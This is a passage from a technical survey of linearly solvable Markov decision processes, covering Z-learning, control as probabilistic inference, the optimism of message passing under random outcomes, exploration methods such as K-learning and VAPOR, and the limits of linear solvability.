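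A solution exists for any set of costs if the matrix with rows p_a has full row rank, meaning that no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. This requires at least as many possible next states as actions. (Todorov's 2009 supplement swaps the words "row" and "column" here.) For example, if a state has the actions "left", "right" and "toss a coin between them", the third row is the average of the first two, so the embedding works only if the coin toss costs exactly log 2 less than the average of the other two actions.

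The 2006 test used a grid with obstacles, in which each action reached its intended neighbour with probability 0.8 and costs were random numbers between 1 and 10. The R² between the true values and those of the embedded problem was 0.986. The embedded values were lower, which Todorov attributed to the LMDP agent having more controls to choose from. R² ignores any constant shift or stretch, so it can be high despite this difference and is a poor measure of how good the resulting policy is.

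The 2009 test measured the policy's performance on a machine repair problem. The machine has 100 levels of wear and runs for 50 time steps. It tends to deteriorate without repair, and running it costs 0.02 per level of wear. At each step the operator picks one of ten levels of repair, which cost from 0 to 0.9. R² was 0.993, and the policy from the embedding cost 0.9% more than the optimum, compared with 64% more for a random policy. Todorov had no theoretical error bounds but had found the approximation very accurate in practice.

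The traveller from the first section shows how this can go wrong. The only action at the dock is boarding, which succeeds half the time. This gives one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. The 2006 paper suggests the smallest, which makes boarding succeed half the time under the passive dynamics and sets q to the cost of an attempt. This solution reproduces the cost of the boarding action exactly. But the LMDP agent can also change the probabilities, and it can make boarding certain for a KL cost of only log 2, or 0.69. The LMDP therefore underestimates the cost of taking the ferry.

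| Price of one boarding attempt | True cost by ferry | True cost by bridge | Probability that the LMDP agent goes to the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.34 |

At a price of 3, the embedding sends the traveller to the ferry, at a cost of 7 instead of 5. Multiplying all the costs by ten doesn't change the optimal policy of the ordinary problem, but it makes this error worse. Certain boarding still costs only 0.69, so the probability of going to the dock rises above 0.999. Todorov recommended such scaling when q comes out negative, and wrote in a preprint of the 2006 paper that its effect "remains to be studied numerically".

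When actions have certain outcomes, there are no chance outcomes for the agent to influence. Dvijotham and Todorov show that every such deterministic MDP is a limit of LMDPs as the costs scale up. Consistent with this, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* later tested the linear method on a decision tree with seven levels, two branches at each node and random costs, and the method came close to the lowest possible average cost. So the embedding is safest where outcomes are nearly certain, and the good result on the noisy machine-repair problem does not carry over to noisy problems in general.

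### Learning from observed steps

Z-iteration needs the matrix M. Z-learning estimates z from experience instead. The agent watches the passive dynamics, and each time it leaves a state x with cost q and lands in x', it updates one entry of its table:

ẑ(x) ← (1 - η) ẑ(x) + η exp(-q) ẑ(x'),

where the step size η shrinks over time. Suppose that in the corridor ẑ(3) is 0.2, ẑ(2) is 0.04 and η is 0.1. A step from state 3 to the goal raises ẑ(3) to 0.217, and a step back to state 2 lowers it to 0.181. Both steps are equally likely, and over many of them ẑ(3) settles near its true value of 0.191.

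Z-learning works because z(x) is an average over passive steps, which a running average of samples can estimate. The linear equation contains no minimum, so Z-learning has no actions to compare and, unlike Q-learning, doesn't need a separate value for each action. *Data-Driven Learning and Load Ensemble Control* (2020) contains a proof that Z-learning converges for problems with a fixed end time, under the usual condition that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The proof starts at the last time step and works backwards.

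To compare fairly with Q-learning, Todorov built an LMDP and an ordinary MDP with exactly the same cost-to-go. The LMDP was a grid with obstacles, where each cell has up to nine possible next cells and each step costs 1. He solved it and turned the optimal law at each cell into an ordinary action with the same probabilities and total cost. The other actions at that cell had the same cost but assigned those probabilities to different neighbours. He tuned the step sizes separately for each method.

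In the 2006 version, Z-learning and Q-learning learned from the same random behaviour. They did equally well on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. Z-learning also did better in 2009. Its advantage is probably due to having one table entry to fill per cell, while Q-learning has up to nine. The problem was also constructed to belong to the LMDP class, so the results do not show how the methods compare on problems outside it.

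Learning from passive behaviour is slow in large problems, as *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* points out, because the agent follows a random walk. From the far end of a 100-state corridor, a random walk takes 10,100 steps on average to reach the goal, while the optimal policy takes about 110. The agent can instead act greedily, drawing each step from the distribution û that would be optimal if the current estimate ẑ were right. Multiplying the new term in the update by the importance weight p(x'|x)/û(x'|x) corrects for sampling from û instead of p. The weight also removes noise as learning proceeds. If û were optimal and ẑ were right, the weighted term would equal z(x) whatever the next state.

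But the weight contains the passive dynamics p, so greedy Z-learning has to know them. In the 2009 test, greedy Z-learning knew p and greedy Q-learning did not, so only the runs with random behaviour give a fair comparison. Todorov thought an agent could presumably learn p as it went, but he had not developed the method. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) still lists access to p as a requirement.

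Z-learning can estimate costs without a model, but the agent needs p, the default probability of each move from each state, to act on the result. This is because the optimal law multiplies p by z. An agent can read its action directly from a finished Q-table, whereas a finished table of z only ranks the states.

Besides saving time, the absence of a minimum in the Z-learning update makes it easier to run on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it handles only addition and multiplication well. Taking a minimum requires comparing numbers, which is hard under encryption. In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka (2025) ran Z-learning under encryption on a 9-by-9 grid for 5,000 episodes, using a polynomial approximation of the update rule. The estimates converged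 with an error that they consider acceptable. Their version works only for problems with deterministic actions and no discounting.

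## The linear equation as sum-product message passing, 2008 to 2023

Statisticians already had an equation of the same form as the linear Bellman equation, and a standard algorithm for solving it. It belongs to the hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state moves by chance from step to step while an observer receives measurements whose probabilities depend on it. Let g(x) be the probability, in state x, of the measurement that the observer received. The backward message r(x,t) is the probability of all the measurements from step t onwards if the hidden state at step t is x. It satisfies

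r(x,t) = g(x) Σ p(x'|x) r(x',t+1).

Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, pointed out that replacing g(x) with exp(-q(x)) turns this into the finite-horizon linear Bellman equation. Every quantity in the control problem then has a counterpart in the estimation problem.

| Control problem | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|
| Passive dynamics p | Movement of the hidden state (the prior) |
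| exp(-q(x)) | Likelihood of the measurement in state x |
| Desirability z(x) | Backward message |
| Cost-to-go v(x) | Minus the log-probability of the measurements still to come |
| Optimal law u* | Probabilities of the next state, given those measurements |

In the three-state corridor, suppose a random walker carries a lamp that stays lit with probability 1/e on each step outside the goal. The desirability z(1) = 0.0082 is the chance that a walker from state 1 reaches the goal with the lamp still lit. The walker goes straight there with probability 1/8, and the lamp stays lit for three steps with probability exp(-3), so the chance of both is 0.0062. About three quarters of the walkers who arrive with a lit lamp therefore went straight. The optimal agent moves right with probabilities 0.82, 0.96 and 0.96, so it also goes straight about three quarters of the time. It takes each path with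 the same probability as the uncontrolled walkers who arrive with a lit lamp.

### From single steps to whole paths

Todorov matched the two equations one step at a time. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the same idea to whole paths. The passive dynamics give every path a prior probability, and exp(-total state cost) acts as its likelihood. The expected total cost of any controlled behaviour is the KL divergence between its distribution over paths and the product of the two. The minimisation is the one from the derivation of the LMDP, with paths in place of next states. The best distribution over paths is the product rescaled to sum to 1, which is Bayes' rule, and the optimal cost is

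v(x) = -log E[ exp(-total state cost) ],

where the average runs over uncontrolled paths from x. An optimal controller is therefore a posterior distribution, and any method for computing or approximating posteriors will also compute or approximate controls.

Rudolf Kalman found the link between control and estimation in 1960, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. According to Todorov, the link was hard to generalise because Kalman had paired the wrong quantities. Kalman matched the curvature of the cost-to-go with the covariance of the estimate, and the matrix that moves the state with its own transpose, but a nonlinear function has no transpose. Todorov instead matched the curvature with the inverse of the covariance, which removes the transposes and agrees with z = exp(-v).

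The new duality covers any hidden Markov model, or in continuous time the usual general form of nonlinear estimation, but only control problems with the KL penalty or its continuous counterpart. Todorov conjectured that control problems outside this class may have no matching estimation problem.

An earlier inference method by Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey allows arbitrary rewards for states and actions, but it must compute backward messages for one policy, improve the policy and repeat. Kappen and colleagues note that with a KL penalty, the messages give the optimal control in a single pass.

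### Putting actions back

The best-known account is Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine works with actions, and with rewards r instead of costs. At each step he adds a binary variable for whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability that it was to exp(r(x,a)). This requires rewards of zero or less, unless an unnormalised weight replaces the probability. Planning then becomes inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

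Two messages answer it. β(x,a) is the probability that all steps from now to the end are optimal, starting with action a in state x, and β(x) is the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. At the last step β(x,a) is just exp(r(x,a)). Working backwards from there,

β(x,a) = exp(r(x,a)) Σ p(x'|x,a) β(x')
β(x) = Σ π₀(a|x) β(x,a),

where π₀ is the default policy and the β(x') on the right belongs to the following step. Bayes' rule then gives the policy as a ratio of the two messages:

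π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) β(x,a) / β(x).

Levine takes π₀ to be uniform, which loses no generality because any other default policy can be represented by adding log π₀ to the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the two lines combine into one. Averaging p(x'|x,a) over the default policy gives the passive dynamics, and the result is the linear Bellman equation with β in place of z.

Let Q(x,a) = log β(x,a) and V(x) = log β(x). Taking logarithms turns the second line into V(x) = log Σ π₀(a|x) exp(Q(x,a)), a soft maximum over actions. If each action leads with certainty to one state x', the first line becomes Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + V(x'). Together these form the soft Bellman equation, so multiplying and summing messages is the same computation as dynamic programming with a soft maximum.

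Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had run almost the same recursion ten years earlier for a different purpose, inferring what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. Their model makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They fitted it to GPS records of 25 drivers covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53% of 7,403 held-out trips. The fastest route did so on 43% of trips, and the best competing method that learned from the drivers did so on 51%.

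They also give an example in which the default matters. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, but two of them share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model based only on action values splits the first choice evenly, giving 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. The sums in their recursion have no π₀ weights. With a random walk as the default, message passing would also give 50%, 25% and 25%, because a random walker takes the separate road half the time.

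### The cost of an exact answer

The name "sum-product" refers to summing over paths whose probabilities are products. With two possible moves at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ paths, and each path's probability is a product of 50 factors. Paths that meet in the same state have the same possible continuations, so the recursion can sum over one step at a time without listing every path. The result is exact on a chain of variables.

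Each backward step still sums over every state, action and successor, which takes as many multiplications as a sweep of value iteration. The linear Bellman equation relates states directly to their successors, so it avoids the sum over actions. Sparse problems need far fewer multiplications. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible turns, each with a deterministic outcome, so one backward step needs only about 900,000 multiplications.

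Problems with several agents are much harder. Kappen and colleagues study a hunting game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes two to catch a stag, which is worth more. Two hunters on a 5-by-5 grid have 625 joint positions, and exact message passing solves the game. At λ = 10 each hunter goes for a hare, and at λ = 0.1 they cooperate to catch the stag. Ten hunters on a grid of 400 cells have about 10²⁶ joint positions, too many to store in a table.

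But the hunters move independently by default, and only the final reward connects them. Kappen and colleagues split that reward into small factors and ran belief propagation, which passes the same kind of messages around a network of variables. The method is exact on trees and approximate on networks with loops. It gave sensible plans for the ten hunters, but the number of rounds rose quickly as λ fell. At very low λ, where the soft problem is closest to the ordinary one, it sometimes failed to converge within 500 rounds.

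Kappen and colleagues' second test was a planning task in which an agent moves identical blocks one at a time between neighbouring stacks. The junction tree algorithm, an exact method that groups variables into clusters, needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for 4 blocks and 6 locations, largely because the representation has a separate variable for the height of each stack. Four identical blocks can stand on six locations in only 126 ways, so a plain table of arrangements would have solved the problem easily. For 40 blocks on 8 locations, which have about 63 million arrangements, they used an approximate method that needed only 27 megabytes but took about an hour for each time step.

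Continuous states need some reduction before these methods apply. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, treated a robot's continuous state as the observations of a hidden Markov model with a few discrete hidden states, and solved the control problem over the hidden states. With an ordinary hidden Markov model, the control computation was exact but worked only in low dimensions. Splitting the hidden state into several parallel chains let the method handle more dimensions but made the solution approximate.

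Another option is to train a function to predict each message from the state and action instead of solving for it. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, describe ordinary Q-learning methods this way. Training spreads the computation needed for inference over many states, but the recursion is no longer exact.

### Sums and maxima

Replacing each sum in the backward pass with a maximum gives the max-product algorithm, which finds the single most probable path. From state 1 of the corridor, this is the direct walk, with a weight of 0.0062. The negative logarithm of that weight is 5.08, while the sum gives a cost-to-go of 4.80, which is lower because the sum also counts slower walks. At λ = 0.1 the slower walks hardly matter, and both methods give 3.21.

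Todorov showed that finding the most probable path is a deterministic control problem in which the cost of each step is minus the logarithm of its passive probability. This brings back the optimisation over moves, which makes the equation nonlinear. Sum-product message passing keeps the equation linear because it sums over moves instead of choosing the best one.

Solving an ordinary MDP requires alternating between maximizing over the agent's actions and averaging over chance outcomes. The order must match the order of events, because the agent can react to an outcome only after seeing it. Kappen and colleagues point out that this ordering makes general decision problems hard for inference methods, and that the Bellman equation can handle it only because an MDP has a simple chain structure. Sum-product avoids the difficulty by summing over both actions and outcomes. This is harmless when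 every action has a certain outcome, but it changes the problem when outcomes are uncertain.

### A gamble

With chance in the picture, the logarithm of the first message is

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + log Σ p(x'|x,a) exp(V(x')),

where the ordinary Bellman equation would have Σ p(x'|x,a) V(x'). The outcomes now go through a soft maximum, just as the actions do. Levine calls the result optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the sum even if terrible ones are just as likely.

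Suppose one action gives a reward of -1 for certain, and another gives 0 or -10 with equal probability, for an average of -5. The gamble's message is ½ + ½ exp(-10), or 0.50002, so message passing gives it a value of log 0.50002, or -0.69, which is better than -1. With a uniform default policy, the agent gambles 58% of the time, compared with 2% if it used the true average.

| Treatment of the coin | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Average reward |
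|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | -0.69 | 58% | -3.30 |
| Ordinary average | -5 | 2% | -1.07 |

The value -0.69 is -log 2, the KL penalty for turning a fair coin into one that always lands the right way. Message passing solves a problem in which the agent can make this change by accepting the penalty, just as the LMDP agent in the ferry example could make boarding certain. If the agent does have that control, -0.69 is the correct value. Otherwise, the recursion computes what the agent probably did given that all went well, and a good result is evidence of luck as well as of good choices.

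As with the ferry, lowering the temperature λ, which is the same as scaling up all the rewards, makes the mistake worse. In the limit as λ goes to zero, the agent assumes the best possible outcome of every action. So when outcomes are uncertain, this recursion does not recover the ordinary control problem in that limit, contrary to the usual statement.

The same effect occurs with discounting. Levine describes a discount factor γ as a probability 1 - γ, after every step, of moving to a final state with no further reward. This standard device keeps the message recursion linear, unlike the discounted equation z = M(z^γ), but it also lets the agent influence when the process ends. Take a process with no choices that costs 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.9. The discounted cost is 10. The recursion gives β = exp(-1)(0.9β + 0.1), so β = 0.055 and the cost is 2.90. The imagined agent accepts an added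 cost to raise its chance of stopping from 10% to 67% at every step.

Ziebart and colleagues faced the problem in 2008 because their method also summed over random outcomes. They justified this sum by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road network, where a turn leads to a known street.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

The repair is to keep the dynamics out of the agent's reach. Levine derives it by variational inference, which replaces a posterior distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. In his family, next states always follow the true p(x'|x,a), and only the policy π is free. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for every such policy

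log P(all steps optimal) ≥ E[ Σ ( r(x,a) - log π(a|x) ) ] + a constant,

where the sum runs over time steps. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel. What remains to maximise is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning takes its name from this objective.

Working backwards from the last step gives

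Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ p(x'|x,a) V(x')
V(x) = log Σ π₀(a|x) exp(Q(x,a)),

with the policy π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(Q(x,a) - V(x)). The soft maximum over actions is still there, but outcomes now go through an ordinary average. In the example, the gamble is worth -5 again.

For the choice between the certain reward and the gamble, the log-probability on the left is -0.83, while the best value on the right, including the constant, is -1.67. Closing this gap requires letting the variational family include a loaded coin. The exact posterior gives the bad policy and the restricted approximation gives the good one, so more accurate inference would make the policy worse here, although a gap in variational inference usually means the approximation is poor.

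Exponentiating the repaired equation shows what happens to linearity:

exp(Q(x,a)) = exp(r(x,a)) Π exp(V(x'))^p(x'|x,a),

where Π multiplies over all next states. The messages now enter through a geometric mean, as in Kárný's equations, so the linear equation survives only where outcomes are certain.

How much computation the repair adds depends on the kind of problem. With a fixed end time it adds little, because one backward pass over states, actions and successors gives the exact answer with or without it. The linear equation could be solved in one step for problems with a goal to reach, and by computing an eigenvector for average cost over an endless run. The repaired equation needs repeated sweeps for both. In every case, the optimal policy still follows from a formula once the values are known.

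Before Levine's tutorial, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) had derived the repaired equation by a different route in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent in a random environment does not know the next state until it has acted, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. They therefore maximised the entropy of each action given only what the agent had seen up to that point, and obtained the recursion with an ordinary average over outcomes. Replacing the remaining soft maximum with a hard one turns this recursion into value iteration.

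They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The program received five imperfect hovering demonstrations, each 100 time steps long, and had to infer the cost function behind them. The controller it then derived did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, while one from a competing method performed poorly. Because the helicopter had linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the value function stays quadratic at every step and the repaired equation has a closed-form solution. An exact solution is therefore sometimes possible even when the equation is no longer linear, though few problems have this form.

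### Uncertainty about the rewards

The agent in the gamble knows the odds, but reinforcement learning also has to handle cases where the agent doesn't know an action's rewards until it tries it. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the framework in Levine's tutorial ignores this uncertainty, and that its "posterior" therefore has little to do with the probability that an action is the best.

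Their example has a single state and N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and all the others except action 2 give slightly less than 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or -2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. One try reveals which, so with many rounds left the agent should try action 2 immediately. If the reward is -2, the agent loses 3 compared with taking action 1, so the expected loss from trying is 1.5.

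Soft Q-learning, which follows from the soft Bellman equation, uses only the average reward of each action, which is 0 for action 2 and about 1 for every other action. With 10 actions and temperature λ = 1, it tries action 2 about once in 25 rounds, and with λ = 0.2 about once in 1,300. Even at the best temperature, which makes all actions equally likely, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a total loss of 2 regardless of the number of actions.

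O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same pattern in a task called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and falls one row per step. The only reward is at the bottom right, and the agent must move right at every step to reach it. Each move right has a small cost. An agent that explores at random needs exponentially more attempts as the grid grows. Thompson sampling scaled well and soft Q-learning did not, whether they used tables or small neural networks.

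Their remedy, K-learning, keeps the soft maximum over actions and the ordinary average over next states. It adds a bonus to each action's reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The bonus comes from applying log E[exp] to the agent's beliefs about an action's value. At λ = 1 this formula gives action 2 a value of log(½ exp(2) + ½ exp(-2)) = 1.33, which is more than action 1's reward of 1, so the agent tries action 2. The total loss is at most 2.2.

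This is the same optimistic formula that went wrong with the coin. It is useful when the agent is ignorant about an action, because trying the action replaces the belief with a fact and removes the optimism. Tossing a known coin teaches the agent nothing about the next toss, so the optimism is never corrected.

The criticism does not apply to the linear Bellman equation. Todorov and Kappen assumed known costs and dynamics, and O'Donoghue and colleagues accept the duality for such problems. They object to reading the messages as beliefs when the agent still has to learn the rewards.

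Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, worked out that the posterior should be the probability, for each state x and action a, that the optimal policy would reach x and take a, given the agent's beliefs. The agent's policy is again a ratio, the probability for (x,a) divided by the sum of the probabilities for all actions in x.

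A chain of L states shows the difference between asking whether an action is optimal at a state and asking whether the optimal policy reaches that state and takes the action. At each state, the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives +1 or -1 with equal probability, so moving right is optimal at every state with probability one half. A policy that moves right with that probability at each state, as soft Q-learning does, needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end, or about a million for 20 states. But the optimal policy reaches the second state only if the last state gives +1, and it then continues to the end. A policy that follows the correct posterior therefore moves right with probability one half at the first state and with certainty afterwards, so it reaches the end in two attempts on average.

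Computing this posterior is intractable in general, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR. If d(x,a) is the probability of visiting a state and taking an action there, VAPOR maximises

Σ d(x,a) [ r̄(x,a) + σ(x,a) √(-2 log d(x,a)) ],

subject to the constraint that some policy can produce these visit probabilities. Here r̄ is the expected reward and σ measures how uncertain the agent is about it. The extra term favours places that the agent knows little about and would otherwise rarely visit. The problem is concave, so standard solvers can find its global maximum, but it is not a linear system, and the agent has to solve it again before every episode. In effect, each state and action has its own temperature. Forcing all the temperatures to be equal gives K-learning, apart from some small extra terms.

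When the dynamics are also unknown, Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that VAPOR's total loss grows roughly as L√(SAT), where L is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. This is within a factor of about √L of the best possible. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play. It needed about two thirds as much play to match the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

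## Which control problems fit, 2009 to 2026

At the end of the 2009 paper, Todorov listed the conditions that make the Bellman equation linear. The control cost must be a KL divergence, which he considered "not particularly restrictive". The controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions, which he called "a more significant limitation". The control cost must also be high where the noise is small.

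### The price of control

The derivation of the LMDP merges the price and the expected cost-to-go into one logarithm, and most other prices do not allow this. Take the coin for which heads costs 1, and exchange the two distributions in the price, so that the agent pays KL(p‖u) instead of KL(u‖p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

u(x') = p(x') / (v(x') + μ),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two outcomes μ solves a quadratic equation, and with ten outcomes a polynomial of degree ten. The best coin now shows heads 29% of the time, close to the 27% under the usual price, but exponentiating v no longer makes the Bellman equation linear.

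The weight λ on the control cost must also be the same in every state. If λ varied, the equation at x would contain z(x') raised to the power λ(x')/λ(x), much as discounting raises it to the power γ.

The costs are much less restricted. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026) prove in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that they may even depend on the transition from x to x'. Multiplying each p(x'|x) by exp(-cost/λ) for that transition, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, gives new passive dynamics and a new state cost with the same solution.

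The passive dynamics fix the cost of every action, so the designer cannot set those costs separately. At λ = 1, forcing an outcome that has passive probability 1/1000 costs 6.9, about ten times as much as forcing the outcome of a fair coin flip.

### Realisable next states

Todorov's agent chooses next-state probabilities directly, but most agents choose from a list of actions. Esterhuysen and Jonsson therefore explicitly assume that, for any positive weights w(x'), some policy produces the next-state probabilities w(x')p(x'|x), rescaled to sum to 1. Deterministic problems meet this condition because the agent can choose among its actions with any probabilities.

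Few other problems fit. The weights can put nearly all the probability on a single next state, which no mixture of noisy actions can do. The assumption therefore requires that, for every next state the default behaviour can reach, some action leads there for certain. A problem can include noisy actions only in addition to these.

In the three-state corridor, the optimal law moves right with probabilities 0.82, 0.96 and 0.96. If each intended move goes the wrong way a fifth of the time, the agent can move right with probability at most 0.8, so it can't follow this law in any state. The linear equation gives a cost-to-go of 4.80 from state 1, but the lowest this agent can achieve, with the same KL penalty on next-state probabilities, is 5.31.

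The linear solution is exact for a particular problem if the agent can produce that problem's optimal law, even if it cannot produce every law. If moves go wrong one time in a hundred, for example, the agent can produce all three probabilities in the optimal law, so the linear solution is exactly right. As the temperature falls, the optimal law approaches certainty, and an agent whose moves sometimes go wrong eventually cannot produce it.

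In Esterhuysen and Jonsson's algorithms, the learner samples its next state from its estimate of the optimal transition distribution and never computes a policy. This is harmless in a simulated grid, but a physical system needs an action that produces those transition probabilities. The LMDP assumption that the controller can choose them directly guarantees that such an action exists.

### Noise and control in the same directions

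In continuous time, the linearly solvable problems have the dynamics

dx = a(x)dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω),

where a is the drift, ω is random noise and the matrix B determines which directions the control u can push. The noise goes through the same B. For a point mass with a position and a velocity, the control is a force that changes the velocity, so the noise must also be a random force. A disturbance that shifts the position directly doesn't fit.

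Consider a boat whose engine pushes it forwards or backwards while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Its forward position x₁ has noise of variance ν₁ and an engine cost of ½Ru². Its sideways position x₂ has noise of variance ν₂ and no control. Minimising over u and substituting v = -λ log z, as in the one-variable case, leaves the squared terms

[ ½ν₁λ - λ²/(2R) ] (z₁/z)² + ½ν₂λ (z₂/z)²,

where z₁ and z₂ are the derivatives of z in the two directions. Choosing λ = ν₁R removes the first term, but nothing removes the second. The equation is nonlinear unless the wind stops or the boat gets a sideways thruster, whose price would have to be λ/ν₂.

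Suppose the wind puts the boat off course by a random distance with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cost of missing the berth is five times the square of that distance. The expected cost is 5. Dropping the leftover term and solving the linear equation with λ = 1 gives ½ log 11, or about 1.20, which is correct for a boat that can push against the wind at the KL cost. A sheltered channel with a cost of 3 would then look worse than open water, although its expected cost is lower by 2.

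The equality λ = νR has to hold in every state and every direction. If one direction has a hundredth of the noise variance of another, its control penalty R must therefore be a hundred times larger. Real machines rarely meet this condition, since greater precision doesn't make a motor use more fuel.

If the noise is uniform, the designer can choose λ to match any control-cost weight R, but small noise can then make z underflow. With R = 1 and ν = 0.01, λ is 0.01, and z underflows in double precision once the cost-to-go exceeds about 7.45. Todorov's suggestion of raising the state costs to compensate has the same limit.

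### Rewards that depend on the action

State costs cannot express that one action burns more fuel than another. In a deterministic problem, treating each pair (x,a) of a state and an action as a single state solves this. After the pair (x,a), the process moves to x' and the default policy π₀ draws the next action a'. With the reward r(x,a) in the exponent, the matrix of the linear Bellman equation becomes

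P̃[(x,a),(x',a')] = exp(r(x,a)/λ) p(x'|x,a) π₀(a'|x').

Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues call this the tilted matrix in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021). If the process runs forever, the solution is the eigenvector z(x,a) for the largest eigenvalue ρ. The average reward per step, after subtracting the control penalty, is λ log ρ, and the optimal policy chooses a with probability proportional to π₀(a|x) z(x,a). Arriojas and colleagues put the current state-action pair in the columns, so their solution is a left eigenvector. For problems with a goal, Esterhuysen and Jonsson use the same pairs but solve a linear system instead.

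For example, a van is parked on street A, which costs 1 per hour, or on street B, which is free. Moving it to the other street costs 2. With λ = 1 and a default policy that stays or moves with equal probability, the tilted matrix is as follows.

| From | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
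| B, move | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.514, so the average reward is -0.67 per hour. The optimal policy moves the van away from A with probability 0.64 and keeps it on B with probability 0.97.

Most rows of the matrix sum to less than 1. Arriojas and colleagues treat the shortfall as the probability that the process ends at that step. The eigenvector describes an infinitely long run, so it approximates a finite problem well only if the run is long. In a 10-by-10 maze, its values agreed with dynamic programming for trajectories of 290 steps but not 20.

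If action a leads from x to f(x,a), then z(x) = Σ π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/λ) z(f(x,a)) is linear without state-action pairs, and the van needs only a 2-by-2 matrix. Dvijotham and Todorov derive this version by making the passive probability of each action proportional to exp(-cost). The larger table is useful for learning because the agent can read its policy from z(x,a) without a model, which it cannot do in Z-learning.

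The tilted matrix also exists when outcomes are random, and Arriojas and colleagues present it as a linear solution for more general MDPs. But the resulting policy is then optimistic about random outcomes, as in the gamble in the previous section. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues restrict their method in *EVAL* (2025) to deterministic dynamics for this reason.

### Attitudes to risk

An LMDP minimises expected cost, regardless of how much the cost varies. Risk-sensitive control instead minimises (1/α) log E[exp(α × total cost)]. For small α, this is roughly the mean plus α/2 times the variance, so a positive α makes the agent avoid risk and a negative α makes it seek risk.

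Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, keep the equation linear by changing the price along with the objective. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence,

D(p‖u) = log [ Σ p(x')^α u(x')^(1-α) ] / (α(α - 1)),

which tends to the usual KL(u‖p) as α goes to 0 and to the exchanged KL(p‖u) as α goes to 1. The best u is still p(x')exp(-v(x')), rescaled to sum to 1. With z = exp(-(1-α)v), the Bellman equation becomes

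z(x) = exp(-(1-α)q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

This is the equation of an ordinary LMDP with temperature 1/(1-α), but the control law weights next states by exp(-v) instead of z. For positive α, the agent therefore departs further from the passive dynamics than that LMDP's agent would. In the corridor with α = ½, the cost-to-go from state 1 rises from 4.80 to 5.93, and the probabilities of moving right rise to 0.84, 0.98 and 0.99.

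The limit α = 1 also explains why the KL penalty with its arguments exchanged, KL(p‖u), fails in the coin example. This penalty leads to a linear equation only for an agent with the risk aversion of that limit. To get a linear equation, the designer has to match the control penalty to the agent's attitude to risk.

Dvijotham and Todorov tested the method on a point mass moving over two hills, one taller and steeper than the other, with low costs near the peaks. On a 101-by-101 grid the solver took about half a second. With α = 0.1 the controller kept the mass on the shorter, broader hill, where a small push is less likely to send it down. With α = -0.1 the mass spent more time on the taller one, and with α = 0 it divided its time almost evenly. They left open whether this is the most general linearly solvable family. The family still requires noise and control to act in the same directions.

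### Playing against an adversary

In *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, Dvijotham and Todorov call that requirement "a serious limitation for many real systems" and remove it. In their game, a controller shifts the default probabilities of the actions, and an adversary who sees the new probabilities shifts them again to raise the cost. Each player incurs a KL penalty for its shift. Neither player can influence the random outcome of the chosen action, so the boat in the crosswind fits.

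The Bellman equation is linear in v itself, with no exponential:

v(x) = q(x) + Σ π₀(a|x) p(x'|x,a) v(x'),

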